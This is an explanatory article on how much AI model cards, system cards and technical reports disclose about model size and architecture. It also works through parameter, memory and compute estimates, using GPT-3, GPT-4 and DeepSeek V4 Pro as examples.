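# What model cards and technical reports reveal about the size and design of AI systems

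## What are model cards, technical reports and parameter counts?

Model cards, system cards and technical reports are documents in which AI developers describe the models they release. They range from one page to more than two hundred and cover what a model is for, how the developer trained and tested it, and where it tends to fail. Some also give the model's size, usually as a parameter count. A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a large language model (the kind of AI model that reads and writes text) typically has billions of them.

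Outsiders depend on these documents more for closed models than for open-weight ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and count them. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's products or a paid interface for programmers (an API), so they have to rely on what the developer discloses about its size and design, or on estimates where the developer discloses nothing.

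### The model card

The model card began as a proposal about fairness. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) wrote *Model Cards for Model Reporting* in response to a series of failures that came to light only after companies had put their models to use. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, who then worked with other researchers to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers got very little warning from the documentation for such models, if there was any. The nine researchers who proposed model cards, eight of them at Google, wanted every released model to come with a one- or two-page record that broke down test results by group. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so people often cite it under that year.

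"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. None of them is devoted to size. The closest entry is "model type", under model details, which covers the basic architecture, such as a convolutional neural network, a design common in image recognition. The checklist also includes "parameters", alongside training algorithms and fairness constraints, but not the number of parameters. The paper's two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that scores comments for toxicity, describe the architecture only by name.

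Leaving out the number of parameters is reasonable given the card's purpose. Someone deciding whether to run the smile detector on pictures of older men needs to know that it wrongly finds smiles on them more often than on other groups, and the number of parameters would not help with that decision. The researchers also took care not to push companies into revealing trade secrets, and the training data entry on the toxicity card begins with the word "Proprietary". People now search model cards for information about size and design, which the format was not meant to provide.

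The model card format has no built-in check on accuracy, which Mitchell and colleagues wrote "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and they recommended outside audits as well.

The format has since spread well beyond Google. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, the card is the README file in a model's folder, according to the site's documentation page *Model Cards*. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the writing among three roles: the developer who ran the training, a "sociotechnic" who understands the model's effects on society, and a project organizer. The basic description near the top of the card should include the architecture, while a fuller section on technical specifications is optional. The template also has a field for "checkpoint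 sizes", a checkpoint being a saved copy of the parameters. A checkpoint's size in gigabytes depends on both the number of parameters and the number of bits used to store each one, so quantization, which stores parameters with fewer bits, shrinks the file without changing the parameter count.

Hugging Face's *Building a model card* states that developers can publish a model without a card or leave sections out. Still, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found an entry on architecture in more than 90% of them. These entries can contain very little detail. Google's *Explore a model card*, a guide to the company's own cards, gives "transformer-based" as an example of what a reader might learn about architecture, but that term describes nearly every large language model.

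### Technical reports, system cards and configuration files

A technical report is the developer's own paper on how it built a model and how the model performs. It is usually much longer than a model card and closer to a scientific article. The two can overlap. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a study by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, gives the example of Google's PaLM 2, whose model card was an annex to its technical report. A technical report is the natural place for a parameter count, but developers can choose not to include one, and OpenAI left it out of the GPT-4 report. Practitioners increasingly use model cards instead of technical reports, according to *What's documented in AI?* (2024), partly because developers can keep the cards up to date.

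System cards address a different problem, which is that a product may contain several models. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a prototype card for the system that ranks posts in an Instagram feed. Meta argued that a card for a model alone leaves out much of what matters, because the same image-recognition model may serve one purpose in a system that flags harmful content and another in a system that recommends posts. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, sets out the underlying proposal, which is to describe a system's components, how they interact and what data passes between them. OpenAI adopted the name, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on an image generator, credits both model cards and system cards in a footnote.

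The distinction now matters in practice for language models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how OpenAI presents GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that sends each request to one or the other, so its size is not a single number. Two products can also share the same size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical parameters but different safeguards. Anthropic does not disclose their size. Nearly all of the document's more than 200 pages are about evaluations, and less than a page describes the training data and process.

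Outsiders check system cards only in part. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and brought in outside testers for others, including METR, an independent evaluation group. Outsiders sometimes review the finished document too. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, reviews the card for the preceding pair of models but does not test the models themselves. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, on very large computing budgets or on settings that the public API does not offer. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Neither kind of check would confirm a parameter count.

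Open-weight models come with one more source, the configuration file, which is a short list of settings such as the number of layers in the model and their width. A forum thread, *Best Practices for Sharing and Documenting Models on the Hugging Face Hub?*, lists the contents of a good repository as the card, a licence, the configuration files and the weights (another name for the parameters). The developer's software usually generates the configuration file, and any program that loads the model has to read it. Loading the model therefore provides a check that the other documents lack. If the width in the file is wrong, the stored parameters do not fit the shape the program expects and the model fails to load, whereas a wrong number in a model card can go uncorrected for years.

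### Counting parameters by hand

Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) defines the parameter count as the number of "learnable variables or weights" in a model. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia give the example of a small network with three inputs, a middle layer of four neurons and a final layer of two.

A neuron here is just a sum. Each of the four middle neurons takes the three inputs, multiplies each of them by a number of its own (a weight), adds up the results and then adds one more number (a bias). That makes three weights and one bias per neuron. The two final neurons do the same with the four results from the middle layer, so each has four weights and one bias. The whole count is:

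- weights: (3 × 4) + (4 × 2) = 20
- biases: 4 + 2 = 6
- parameters: 20 + 6 = 26

In everyday use "the weights" means all 26, biases included.

The network has 26 parameters because of its shape, which its designer chooses before training. Training changes the values of the parameters a little at a time until the outputs are right. It doesn't change how many there are, so a network of this shape has 26 parameters whether it performs well or badly.

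The number of parameters in a layer of this sort is the number of inputs times the number of outputs, plus one bias for each output. Raschka, in *Part 2* of a book on machine learning, applies this rule to a layer with five inputs and three outputs and gets 18. A parameter count alone does not identify a network's design. A single layer with twelve inputs and two outputs has 12 × 2 + 2 = 26 parameters, the same number as the network in the slides, even though it has no middle layer.

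### From the small network to a language model

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. That length is called the hidden dimension, or the width of the model, and in a large model it is in the thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and the model produces a probability for every token that could come next.

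In the transformer, the standard design, each layer has two main parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. In "the cat slept because it was tired", attention lets the vector for "it" pick up information from the vector for "cat". The model computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from each in that proportion. The second part, a feed-forward network, then works on each token separately. It is much like the hand-counted network, but far wider.

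In a typical mid-sized model, about 50% of the parameters are in the feed-forward networks, 38% in attention, and 5 to 10% in the table that turns tokens into vectors, according to a rough breakdown on a University of New Mexico teaching page. In a model with 7 billion parameters, that means about 3.5 billion are in the feed-forward networks.

Those proportions are for a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models instead. They replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts, and add a router that selects a few of them for each token. (This router sits inside one model. The one in GPT-5 chooses between whole models, and the two have little in common beyond the name.)

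A model could use eight copies of the toy network as experts, each with its own 26 parameters, and a router with three inputs and eight outputs, one score per expert. By the same rule, the router has 3 × 8 + 8 = 32 parameters, so the model has 8 × 26 + 32 = 240 total parameters. If only the two experts with the highest scores run, each input uses 2 × 26 + 32 = 84 active parameters. A headline that gives one count without specifying which could mislead readers by a factor of nearly three. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes, but the computer still has to store all 240 parameters, since the next input may need different experts.

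Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through it and adjust its parameters so that it predicts the next token better. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills, for example by turning a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Both stages ordinarily change the values of the parameters but not how many there are.

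Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which researchers count in floating point operations (FLOP). Passing one input through the 26-parameter network takes 20 multiplications and 20 additions, or 40 operations, ignoring the simple fixed function that usually follows each sum. Training repeats this for every example and adds the work of adjusting the parameters, so compute grows with both the amount of data and the size of the model. Two models with the same parameter count can differ greatly in training compute if one developer used far more text.

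### Who uses the documents

Researchers who track the field want figures they can put in one table. Epoch AI, a research group, collects parameter counts and training compute for notable models, and Our World in Data republishes them. Developers often leave compute out, so Epoch AI labels how it arrived at each figure. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* (2026) lists categories that include figures reported by the developer and Epoch AI's estimates from the model's design and data, the hardware, the cost or even benchmark scores. A document with no parameter count can still be valuable to these researchers if it gives enough other detail for an estimate.

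Downstream providers, the companies that build their own products on someone else's model, want to know what the model is good at, what the licence permits and what it will cost to run. In user research by Hugging Face, one complaint was about cards with no licence information, which customers need and generally do not have. A company that plans to run an open-weight model on its own machines also needs to know the model's size, because the machines must have enough memory for all the parameters, while a company that pays for a closed model by the token can manage without knowing it.

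Regulators need to work out which models their rules cover, and some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, told NTIA that model cards could give regulators "a starting point in their investigations", while Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, suggested that some disclosures should go to regulators and downstream developers rather than the public. Regulators also want documents they can compare, but NTIA complained that every developer fills them in differently. When an entry is missing, readers can't easily tell whether the developer is hiding the answer or doesn't know it.

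## Which developers publish the size and design of their models?

As of late 2026, whether a developer publishes a model's size and design depends mostly on whether it releases the weights. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer gains nothing by hiding the number and usually prints it on the model card. Most large companies that sell access to closed models don't publish the size. OpenAI helped set that pattern with GPT-4 in 2023, although it had published a full table of model sizes in 2020.

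### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 in the abstract of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The model has 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier dense language model. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. One table lists each model's number of layers, width, number of attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer's attention) and two training settings, batch size and learning rate. All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, and an appendix covers the total compute.

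The researchers could hardly have left out the models' sizes, because they were studying whether larger models are better at learning a task from a handful of examples. To test this, they compared the eight models' scores. Their introduction traces the growth of earlier language models from 100 million parameters to 17 billion.

The table is detailed enough for readers outside the company to find errors in it. In most rows, the width equals the number of heads times the size of each head. For example, the smallest model has 12 heads of size 64 and a width of 768. The model with 13 billion parameters has 40 heads of size 128, which would give a width of 5,120, but the table lists 5,140, probably because of a misprint.

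In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a transformer, trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data and then trained further using human feedback. OpenAI said it was withholding the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

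OpenAI was much more forthcoming about performance. The report covers dozens of exams, from a simulated bar exam, where GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers, to three levels of sommelier theory. It also has a section on forecasting, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) before training had got far. The method was to train much smaller models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fit a curve to their results:

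L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models. The curve predicted GPT-4's loss accurately. But OpenAI didn't give the constants' values with the formula, and it scaled the compute axis of its chart so that GPT-4 sits at exactly 1, so readers can't tell from the formula or the chart how much compute GPT-4 took.

Some readers tried to estimate the model's size from that chart. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticizes the report for omitting almost all the detail needed to understand the architecture, and offers two estimates. The first applies the scaling laws that OpenAI had published for earlier models and gives about 17 trillion parameters. A model that large would have needed around 28 trillion training tokens, some 60 times what was available when OpenAI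 trained GPT-3. The second assumes a mixture-of-experts design that scales like Google's Switch Transformer and gives about 1.1 trillion parameters. The estimates differ by a factor of about fifteen, and OpenAI's report doesn't include enough information to determine which is closer.

### System cards in 2026

OpenAI at least told readers that it was withholding the size of GPT-4, and why. The training section of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no such statement. It describes the training data as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also names Anthropic's web crawler, ClaudeBot, and gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026. It doesn't give the number of tokens in the training data or the number of layers in the model.

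Elsewhere the card is very specific. Anthropic reports that certain kinds of rule-breaking occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The chapter on the model's possible welfare is 27 pages long, and an appendix lists the questions Anthropic asked the model in its welfare interviews. This detail suits a document about safety, but a reader could easily mistake the card for a full description of the model.

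The cards for the preceding and following models are similar. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but the news article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found no meaningful differences between the training section of their card and those of earlier cards. Anthropic made a general statement about its models' training compute in December 2026, but not in a system card.

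Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices and speeds. The new models produce output up to 30% faster than the previous pair and cost less per token. These changes could come from smaller models, better software or a lower profit margin, and customers have no way to tell which.

OpenAI's system cards also give much more space to safety than to data and training. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training starts on page 6 and the next section starts on page 7, while the safety tests run past page 70. The contents list of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has one entry for data and training, and most of the other entries are for risk assessments and safeguards.

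The table compares what three of these documents contain. GPT-3 is a dense model, so its total and active counts are the same.

| | GPT-3 paper (2020) | GPT-4 report (2023) | Claude Fable 5.1 card (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | No figure | No figure |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | No figure | No figure |
| Architecture | Transformer with 96 layers and a width of 12,288 | "Transformer-style model" | "Large language model" |
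| Training tokens | 300 billion | No figure | No figure |
| Training compute | Covered in an appendix | Only relative to smaller models | No figure |

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

For a wider view there is an index that scores companies on what they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition, after ones in 2023 and 2024. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and a foundation model is a large model on which people build many different products.)

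For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators concern what went into the model, such as data and compute, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it. A typical indicator is whether the developer discloses the compute used in the final training run. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public material, used an AI agent to look for documents they had missed, and checked what it found by hand.

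The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

Four of the indicators make up a category called model information. The first requires developers to disclose the model's basic properties, which are its input and output types, size, components and architecture. The other three cover a detailed description of the architecture, any models from which the developer derived this one, and the time and computing power the model needs to run a stated task on stated hardware. Stanford CRFM found that six companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) scored zero on all four.

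The next table shows that result alongside the models involved, which come from Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Wan and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups by overall score, and the last column shows each company's group and that group's average.

| Developer | Model scored | Weights | Points for model information | Group (average score) |
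|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Some | Top (78) |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Some | Top (78) |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.6 | Open | Some | Top (78) |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Some | Middle (36) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | None | Middle (36) |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | None | Middle (36) |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | None | Middle (36) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Some | Middle (36) |
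| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Some | Middle (36) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Some | Middle (36) |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | None | Bottom (15) |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | None | Bottom (15) |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | None | Bottom (15) |

A company can score zero here even if it has published some information about its model. The first indicator requires all the basic properties, so a developer that states everything except the size gets no point for it. A company with some points may still be withholding the size. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 4, so its credit presumably came from one of the other three indicators.

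All six companies with no points were scored for closed models. When a developer releases a model's weights, people can learn most details of its size and architecture from them, regardless of what the developer's documents say. Some model names also include the parameter counts, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. The Index did not score Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but most details of size and architecture are also available for the Kimi models whose weights it has released.

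Open weights do not show what went into training, though. Someone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 still has to rely on DeepSeek for the number of training tokens. Wan and colleagues found that training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Across all the indicators, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the three best-known open-weight developers on the list, averaged only 30.

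Some companies publish size and design details for some models but not for others. Google puts parameter counts in the names of its open-weight Gemma models but publishes none for its main Gemini models. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed the sizes of its open-weight gpt-oss models but scored zero on the Index's model information section for o3. Mistral became known for open-weight models, but the Index scored it for Mistral Medium 3, which is closed. Companies therefore seem to decide what to withhold mostly product by product.

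### Did disclosure really fall?

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The fall from 58 to 41 is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks, because the researchers changed the indicators between the two editions. They made several of them stricter, added new topics and merged some old ones. The model information category now covers more properties with fewer indicators, so a company that published the same facts in both years could have scored lower in the second.

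The list of companies changed too. Four of the 13 were new in 2025, and all four scored below average: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The nine returning companies averaged about 49, so the new ones account for roughly half of the drop.

Companies also cooperated less in 2025, when 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. A company that writes its own report can disclose facts it has never published elsewhere, and in 2024 each company did so on an average of 16.6 indicators. The Index therefore partly measures how willing companies are to answer the researchers' questions.

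However, the new indicators can't explain the whole drop in scores. Every returning company faced the same ones, yet Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also clearly stopped reporting figures they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies on the list, reported in 2024 that it had used 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, but gave no training compute figure in 2025. Disclosure therefore probably did fall, but that accounts for only part of the 17-point drop.

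No newer edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although Wan and colleagues published their paper in a journal that year. The models in the Index are all more than a year old, and most developers have since replaced theirs.

### The case for withholding, and the replies

OpenAI gave its two reasons in half a sentence and did not argue for either. The competitive argument is easier to reconstruct. A developer finds a good design by running many experiments, most of which fail, and a rival who reads the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate can use the results without repeating the experiments. On this view, publishing the GPT-3 table helped OpenAI's competitors.

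That is a good argument for withholding training details, but a weaker one for withholding size. A competitor can copy a learning rate but can do much less with a total parameter count, since many different designs have the same count. The count is more useful for estimating what a model costs to run and, given the published price, how much the developer earns on each token. A company has an ordinary commercial interest in hiding its margin, but customers and regulators have no particular reason to share that interest.

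IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can stay in business while disclosing nearly everything the Index covers. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored, on average, about five times as high as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. This may be because business customers ask for more documentation. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs are also not competing to build the most capable model, so they may have less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI or Google.

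Five leading developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and all ranked in the middle of the Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

The safety argument is harder to assess, because OpenAI did not specify which implications it had in mind. It may have meant misuse, but a parameter count would hardly help someone build a dangerous model, because anyone who can afford to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 can also afford to hire people who know how. It makes more sense to worry about a race, in which news of what works leads more companies to train larger models sooner. But the GPT-4 report itself disclosed that OpenAI could forecast parts of GPT-4's performance from models with a thousandth of the compute or less. That was probably more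 encouraging to a company considering a huge training run than any parameter count.

OpenAI also said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Lawmakers have since taken up a similar form of limited disclosure, in which developers report to regulators in confidence.

A developer can also argue that a published size would mislead people. Readers tend to assume that a bigger model is better, and a total count makes a mixture-of-experts model look far more expensive to run than it is. For a product that switches between several models, no single number is right. These points are true, but most of them are reasons to publish both the total and the active count and to state which model they describe. Withholding the size also doesn't stop people from using bad numbers.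 After OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4, guesses of 1.1 trillion and 17 trillion parameters circulated. For xAI's Grok models, readers have Elon Musk's remarks about their size, which are hard to interpret unless he also explains what he is counting.

When developers withhold these details, it is harder for outside researchers to work out why a model improved. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a bar exam where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI attributed GPT-4's exam results mainly to pretraining rather than to later training on human feedback. But the effect of pretraining depends on the size of the model and the amount and quality of its data, and OpenAI gave no figures for any of these. With GPT-3, outsiders could compare eight models of different sizes trained on the same number of tokens and see how much of the improvement came with size.

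## What can be worked out from a published parameter count and architecture?

When a developer publishes a model's parameter count and architecture, readers can estimate how much memory the model needs, how much arithmetic it does for each token and how much computing its pretraining took. The formulas are simple, but they rest on assumptions that don't hold for some newer designs.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a convenient example because all the necessary figures are public. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a preview of this open-weight mixture-of-experts model in April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. DeepSeek later announced that it was phasing V4 Pro out of its own service in favour of a smaller successor (*Introducing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026), but anyone can still download the weights.

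### Rebuilding the total

The large matrices in V4 Pro have no biases, so the number of parameters in each is its inputs times its outputs, as in the hand-counted network. The dimensions come from the technical report and the configuration file, a copy of which is on Hugging Face. The model has 61 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168. Each layer has 384 experts available to the router, plus one shared expert that runs for every token.

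Each expert in V4 Pro has three matrices. Two of them each turn a token's 7,168 numbers into 3,072, with one acting as a gate that scales the output of the other. The third turns the result back into 7,168 numbers. Each expert therefore has 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 parameters, or about 66 million. With 385 experts in each of 61 layers, the experts have 1,551 billion parameters, or 97% of the stated total.

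Attention takes more steps. Each token's vector produces a query, which the model compares with stored information about earlier tokens. V4 Pro has 128 attention heads of size 512, so a full set of queries is 65,536 numbers long. Converting the 7,168-number vector directly to that length would take 470 million parameters per layer. DeepSeek instead reduces the vector to 1,536 numbers, which takes 11 million parameters, and then expands it to 65,536, which takes 101 million. The model also converts the heads' output back to 7,168 numbers in two steps. It splits the output into 16 groups of 4,096 numbers and shrinks each group to 1,024, which takes 67 million parameters in total. It then converts the resulting 16,384 numbers to 7,168, which takes 117 million.

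The rest of the attention parameters produce and compress the stored information. In 31 of the layers, the model merges the entries for every 128 tokens into one. In the other 30, it merges every four, and a small component called the indexer then picks the 1,024 most relevant merged entries for each new token. These parts add about 11 million parameters to each layer of the first kind and 35 million to each of the second, bringing attention to 307 million and 331 million parameters per layer. Attention across all the layers comes to 19.5 billion parameters.

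The remaining parameters are in the routers, which are tiny, and the vocabulary tables. The vocabulary has 129,280 tokens. One table turns tokens into vectors at the start, and a second table of the same size turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token. Some models use a single table for both, but a setting in the configuration file shows that V4 Pro has two.

| Part | Calculation | Total parameters | Active parameters |
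|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 66.1 million each; 385 per layer, of which 7 run | 1,551.4 billion | 28.2 billion |
| Attention | 31 × 307 million + 30 × 331 million | 19.5 billion | 19.5 billion |
| Routers | 7,168 × 384 × 61 | 0.2 billion | 0.2 billion |
| Vocabulary | 129,280 × 7,168, twice | 1.9 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Sum | | 1,573 billion | 48.8 billion |
| DeepSeek's figure | | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |

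The active column includes the six experts the router picks and the shared expert. It includes the second vocabulary table but not the first, because looking up a row in the first takes no arithmetic.

Both sums round to DeepSeek's figures. The count leaves out an extra block that DeepSeek trained to predict one token further ahead. If that block has the same parts as an ordinary layer, it adds about 26 billion parameters and brings the total to almost exactly 1.6 trillion. Developers differ over whether to count such blocks, and DeepSeek's rounded figure is consistent with both totals.

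Attention has only about 1% of the total parameters but 40% of the active ones, so a mistake in counting them can barely change the total while greatly changing the active count. If a reader took the number and size of the heads from the configuration file and assumed ordinary attention, with four full matrices of 7,168 × 65,536 per layer, they would calculate 115 billion attention parameters. The total would rise to 1.67 trillion, an error of only 6%, but the active count would be 144 billion, nearly three times the correct figure.

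### Memory

A model's weights take up memory equal to the total parameter count times the bytes per parameter. At two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, which many developers use for released weights, V4 Pro would take 3.2 terabytes. But DeepSeek stores most of the experts in four bits. A second settings file, also copied on Hugging Face, lists four bits for the experts and eight as the default for everything else. At half a byte per parameter, the estimate is 800 gigabytes.

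The sizes of the downloadable files provide a check on the simple estimate. On Hugging Face, the first weight file is 1.85 GB, and dozens of 13.9 GB files follow. The first matches a vocabulary table at two bytes per parameter, since 129,280 × 7,168 × 2 is 1.85 billion bytes. Each of the others is about the right size for one layer. A layer's 384 router-selected experts take 12.7 GB at half a byte per parameter, and the rest is probably attention, the shared expert and the scaling factors for the four-bit numbers. Sixty-one layers of 13.9 GB come to about 850 GB, so the simple estimate is roughly 6% too low.

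DeepSeek replaced the preview with a new version in August 2026. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, the new version adds a module for speculative decoding, in which a small component predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, lists the new version's weights at 1.7 trillion parameters and 893 GB. That is again slightly more than half a byte per parameter.

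Storing 1.6 trillion parameters takes between 0.8 and 3.2 terabytes depending on the storage format, so a parameter count alone leaves the memory requirement uncertain by a factor of four. These figures cover only the weights. A running model also needs memory for its inputs, and the amount depends on the attention design.

An operator short of memory can keep some experts in slower, cheaper storage, but this delays the output whenever the router selects one of those experts.

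### Arithmetic per token

Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 2 operations per active parameter. For V4 Pro that is 2 × 49 billion, or 98 billion operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an influential study of how performance changes with size, used this approximation together with a second term for attention:

operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

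Here N is the number of parameters, excluding the vocabulary tables, and the context is the text the model is processing. Only the second term grows with the length of the text, because the model has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones.

In Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, the second term starts to matter when the context is long. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Its parameters account for 810 billion operations per token. A context of about 8,000 tokens adds 34 billion, or 4%, which most people would ignore. The maximum context of about 131,000 tokens adds 541 billion, or 67%.

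V4 Pro accepts contexts of up to a million tokens, but the second term does not apply to its compressed attention, so readers have to work out the number of operations from the design. In a heavily compressed layer, a full context of 1,048,576 tokens shrinks to 8,192 entries. Comparing a new token's queries with one entry and mixing that entry into the result takes about 262,000 operations (four for each of the 65,536 numbers in the queries). For 8,192 entries in each of 31 layers, that makes 67 billion operations. The lightly compressed layers read only the 1,024 entries that the indexer selects, which takes about 8 billion operations in all. But the indexer first has to score all 262,144 entries in each of those layers, which takes about 129 billion.

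Together these add slightly over 200 billion operations to the 98 billion for the parameters, so the simple formula gives only about a third of the true figure when the context is full. Ordinary attention with the same heads would have added 17 trillion. DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its earlier model V3.2, even though V3.2 has fewer active parameters (37 billion).

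Some models also use the same parameters more than once. The *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's catalogue of open-weight designs, includes Inkling 2 Mini, which sends every token through its 12 middle layers three times. It has 3.4 billion active parameters, but with the repetition each token uses the equivalent of 5.4 billion. Doubling the active count therefore gives 6.8 billion operations per token, when the true figure is closer to 10.8 billion.

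V4.1-Flash, which replaced V4 Pro in DeepSeek's service, activates 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Summarizing a long document therefore takes less compute than the 16 billion figure suggests, because nearly all of the tokens are input.

### What the share of experts changes

The designer of a mixture-of-experts model can change how much computation each token needs without changing the total parameter count. If V4 Pro used 12 of its 384 experts for each token instead of six, it would still have 1.6 trillion parameters and take up the same memory. But its active parameter count would rise by 24 billion, to about 73 billion, and each token would need roughly 50% more arithmetic.

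Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists the share of parameters that each of 75 models uses per token. The share is 3.1% for V4 Pro and 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024. The highest is 20.8%, for a small coding model from JetBrains. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has about a third as many parameters as V4 Pro but uses 10% of them, or 55 billion, so it needs slightly more arithmetic per token than V4 Pro does. Raschka cautions that the share doesn't account for attention design, context length, hardware efficiency or other factors.

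Activating only a small share of the parameters also saves less in practice than in theory. Before a chip can use an expert, it has to fetch that expert's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators process many users' tokens at once so that they can share each fetch. With a dense model, one fetch serves the whole batch, but with V4 Pro, different tokens need different experts. If the router chose at random, a batch of 64 tokens would use about 63% of the experts in a layer, and a batch of 256 would use 98%. The chips would then be fetching nearly the whole model to do 3% of its arithmetic for each token. Larger batches make this worthwhile because each expert handles many tokens per fetch, but they need a lot of users and hardware. A company with few users may therefore pay far more per token for a mixture-of-experts model than it would expect from the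 active parameter count.

For the same reason, the formula for operations doesn't give a price or a speed, which also depend on the chips, batch size, input length and arithmetic precision.

### Training compute

Training costs about three times as much per token as running the model. The model first processes the token as usual, at 2 operations per parameter. Then it works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more, because, as *CWM* (2025), a technical report on an open-weight coding model, explains, this step has to compute adjustments for both the weights and the inputs of every layer. The usual formula is therefore:

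training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For mixture-of-experts models, researchers use the active count and not the total, as *ÜberWeb* (2026) does in comparing the training compute of open models.

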